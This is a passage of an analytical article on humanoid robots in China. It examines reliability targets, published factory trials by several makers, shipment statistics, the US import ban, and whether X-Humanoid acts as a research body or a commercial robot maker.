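Outdoors, robots also face heat, rain and uneven ground. At a contest on Mount Tai, a Unitree G1 overheated partway up and its operator withdrew it for safety, according to Science and Technology Daily. If a 75 kg robot stopped on the stairs of a burning building, it could block the firefighters it was supposed to help.

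*China's humanoid robots move from exhibition floors to real-world applications* (Liao, 2026) describes LINGLOONG v2.0, a humanoid designed for fires. It can find a fire with its cameras and use an extinguisher in simulated tasks. The National and Local Co-built Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center, a different organisation from X-Humanoid despite the similar name, developed the robot. A staff member was cautious about its role, calling it mainly "an auxiliary tool".

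Beijing has now set targets that would bring humanoids closer to such jobs. The city's *北京市具身智能机器人产业高质量发展行动方案（2026—2028年）* ("Action plan for the embodied-robot industry, 2026–2028") aims for these figures by 2028:

- a mean time between failures of more than 2,000 hours
- at least four hours of continuous work on one charge
- a design life of more than five years
- a rated load of at least 40% of the robot's own weight
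- an annual failure rate below 10% for the main moving parts and the hands or grippers

To meet the load target, Tiangong 2.0 would have to hold about 29 kg instead of 8 kg. The two failure targets may conflict. If each of 42 joints had a 10% chance of failing in a year, the robot would have about 4.2 joint failures a year, or one every 476 hours if it worked 2,000 hours a year. The joints would have to be more than four times as reliable to meet the target for the whole robot, unless the 10% is for all the moving parts together.

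A robot that met the 2,000-hour target could still fail badly in an emergency. The target covers ordinary failures under ordinary conditions, and smoke or water would make failures more frequent. Inspecting a fenced site by day, with a technician an hour away, would be a more realistic first job for Ultra than rescue.

### What other makers have published

Several other makers have published stronger evidence of factory work than X-Humanoid has, although most of it comes from the companies themselves.

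AgiBot, a Chinese company, makes the wheeled G2. According to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*, a G2 worked continuously for 140 hours on a consumer-electronics line at Longcheer Technology, with a 99.9% success rate. If one robot ran that long without a breakdown, the result would support a mean time between failures of at least 47 hours.

Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a trial of what is almost certainly the same model, though it names the maker as PIABOT Robotics. By the company's count, a G2 at a large electronics manufacturer completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, an average of one task every 12.6 seconds. At that pace, the robot at Longcheer would have attempted about 40,000 tasks and failed about 40, or one failure every three and a half hours.

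The perfect shift is good evidence, but it needs some care. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% has a

0.999²²⁸³ ≈ 10%

chance of completing 2,283 tasks in a row. A company that ran ten such shifts could expect about one perfect one, and would naturally publicise it. The results of every shift would be more informative than the best one.

On another line, a G2 worked on aluminium parts for seat belts. The task took a worker about 18 seconds and the robot "as little as" 12.9, which suggests that 12.9 seconds was the robot's best time rather than its average. At those speeds, the robot would process 279 parts an hour and the worker 200. This is one of the few published cases of one of these robots working faster than a person.

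Galbot's S1, another wheeled robot, works at the battery maker CATL, Bosch and several carmakers, according to a company representative quoted by Liao. The representative called it "a 24-hour worker" that can plan its own routes and change its own batteries. The article doesn't give the robots' working hours, their success rates or how many there are.

Digit, from Agility Robotics, is the best argument for robots with legs. IIoT World reports that it handles bearing components at a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina and has worked more than 65,000 hours across customers' sites. That equals about 32 robots working one shift a day for a year. Agility also has more than $300 million in orders for the next version, spread over several years. These figures don't show how reliable Digit is, because they don't include its failures. In those hours, 65 breakdowns would mean an average of 1,000 hours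 between failures, while 6,500 would mean ten.

UBTech wants to raise its two-legged Walker S2 from at most half of a human worker's efficiency to 80% by 2027, according to MERICS, and to increase production from 500 robots a year to 10,000. Airbus and the chipmaker Texas Instruments have bought the robot, but Airbus called its project "early concept testing". Caijing reports that another robot brand, which it doesn't name, gave a similar figure of 0.5 to 0.7 of a person's output on a display at the celebration of its 20,000th robot.

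| Robot | Moves on | Work | Published result | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot G2 | wheels | electronics line at Longcheer | 140 continuous hours, 99.9% success | not stated |
| G2, trial reported by Xinhua | wheels | electronics manufacturing | 2,283 tasks in eight hours, no errors | the company |
| Galbot S1 | wheels | CATL, Bosch, carmakers | no hours or success rate | no count |
| Agility Digit | two legs | bearing parts at Schaeffler; other sites | over 65,000 hours in total | not stated |
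| UBTech Walker S2 | two legs | factory work | at most half as efficient as a person | UBTech |
| X-Humanoid Tianyi 2.0 | wheels | boxes at Foton Cummins | six boxes in under four minutes | not stated |

X-Humanoid's result, six boxes in an early trial, is by far the smallest. It can't be compared with 140 hours, and the jobs also differ. A G2 repeating one short task at a fixed station has an easier job than a robot putting boxes of several sizes onto bent racks. Still, the center hasn't published the same kind of figure for its own task, though it could.

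Xiaomi, one of the center's shareholders, is a more useful benchmark because its reported results include failures. Caijing cites media reports that Xiaomi's robots took three months to raise their success rate at fitting self-tapping nuts from 90.2% to 98%. This cut failures by about four-fifths, but the robots would still fail once in every 50 attempts. This suggests that a factory project needs months of work after a robot can do the task most of the time.

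### Where all the robots go

China makes far more humanoids than its factories are using. The industry ministry expects production to exceed 100,000 units in 2026, and the ministry's Wei Wei said it had passed 40,000 by the end of June (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*).

Estimates of humanoid shipments vary widely. According to an industry report cited by Liao, China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. Counterpoint, a market research company, puts worldwide shipments in the same period at about 22,000, according to Caijing. The two may define a humanoid differently, for example by including or excluding robots on wheels. Some robots that makers count as produced may also still be in their warehouses.

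Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful than its total:

| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Shows, research and education, data collection | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Guiding visitors and shoppers | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Only about 4,000 robots went to factories and warehouses, and some of those were probably for trials. Peng Zhihui, AgiBot's chief technology officer, said that making 10,000 robots is a victory for manufacturing, while putting 10,000 to work would be a victory for physical AI.

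More robots went to guiding visitors than to manufacturing, which supports Guo's idea of starting small humanoids in commercial services. The figures also explain why Omni's three versions are aimed at research, teaching and shows. X-Humanoid can sell robots to that market now, but those sales will not show whether its robots can work a shift.

Planned capacity is growing much faster than factory demand. Beijing wants to be able to make 200,000 robots a year by 2028. Beijing Youth Daily reports that Lingyi iTech aims for 500,000 a year at its plant alone by 2030, five times the forecast for all of China in 2026. Makers will have to find many more paying customers or cut prices, as Unitree has done.

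Factories remain wary. Xinhua says this is because the training data comes mostly from laboratory demonstrations and doesn't match conditions on site, and because a system that works in one factory is hard to copy to another. Xiong has suggested that local governments subsidise the companies that use robots rather than the ones that make them, to reduce the cost of a failed trial. This would help factories to start, but a subsidised order would be much weaker evidence that the robot pays for itself than a repeat order at full price.

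### The American import ban

Exporting humanoids to the United States has become harder. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications equipment, announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoids, citing national security. Ibrahim and Chan (2026), in *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans*, also report that the Pentagon had recently added Unitree to its list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Beijing has rejected the accusations.

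X-Humanoid showed its robots in Las Vegas in January but hasn't disclosed any American sales, so it may have lost potential sales rather than existing income. Omni came out after the ban and would count as new by any definition. The ban protects Agility from cheap Chinese robots in the United States. Chinese makers will have to compete harder for buyers at home and in the rest of the world, which will put more pressure on the center's prices.

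### A research body or a robot maker?

The center's limited record of factory work matters less if its main job is to help other companies. Xiong takes this view in JRJ's *北京人形CEO熊友军：人形机器人已从“能走”迈向“稳定可靠”* ("X-Humanoid's chief executive: humanoids have gone from 'able to walk' to 'stable and reliable'", 2026). He calls the center a national innovation center run as a company, and says it plays down commercial targets because chasing sales too early could divert resources from basic technical problems. More than 80% of its staff work in research and development. He expects the real boom in the consumer market, but not for at least three to five years.

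Good evidence supports this account. Xiong says the center has served over 100 companies and helped write 49 standards. Its pilot plant builds other organizations' designs, and Beihang's students used its robot and training code for their own half-marathon. By this standard, AgiBot's 140 hours would not be a defeat for the center, particularly if other makers were using the center's data or software.

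However, some figures for its influence are hard to interpret. JRJ reports that people have downloaded the RoboMIND dataset more than 50 million times, while the center's brochure gave nearly 30,000 downloads in July 2025. A more than 1,600-fold increase in 16 months suggests a different way of counting, such as counting every file separately. Ningbo Daily gives the same 50 million figure for all the center's open-source work. The number of working robots that rely on the center's software would be a better measure.

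The case against the center is that it also behaves like a company with robots to sell. It has raised money from investors, announced mass production of Tiangong 3.0 and launched Omni in three versions. It described its robots as working on an "unmanned production line" eight months before the factory called the work exploratory. City officials want sales too. Jiang Guangzhi, who heads Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, told Xinhua in August that robots could go from winning medals to winning orders and move straight from the arena to the workplace.

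Xiong also describes progress more optimistically than his engineer, Guo. He told JRJ in November that Chinese humanoids had already become "stable and reliable", two months after Guo had named reliability as the next aim. As an example, Xiong cited a synchronised television performance in 2016 by more than 500 robots from UBTech, where he worked at the time. A dance routine shows that many robots can repeat the same movements together, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform during a factory shift.

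The center's research role explains its staffing and modest sales better than commercial failure does. That role doesn't justify vague claims about deployment, because a research body has even less reason than a manufacturer to withhold operating hours and failure rates. Once Tiangong 3.0 is in mass production, low sales will also be harder to explain as a choice, because a robot built in volume for production lines and warehouses needs customers there.
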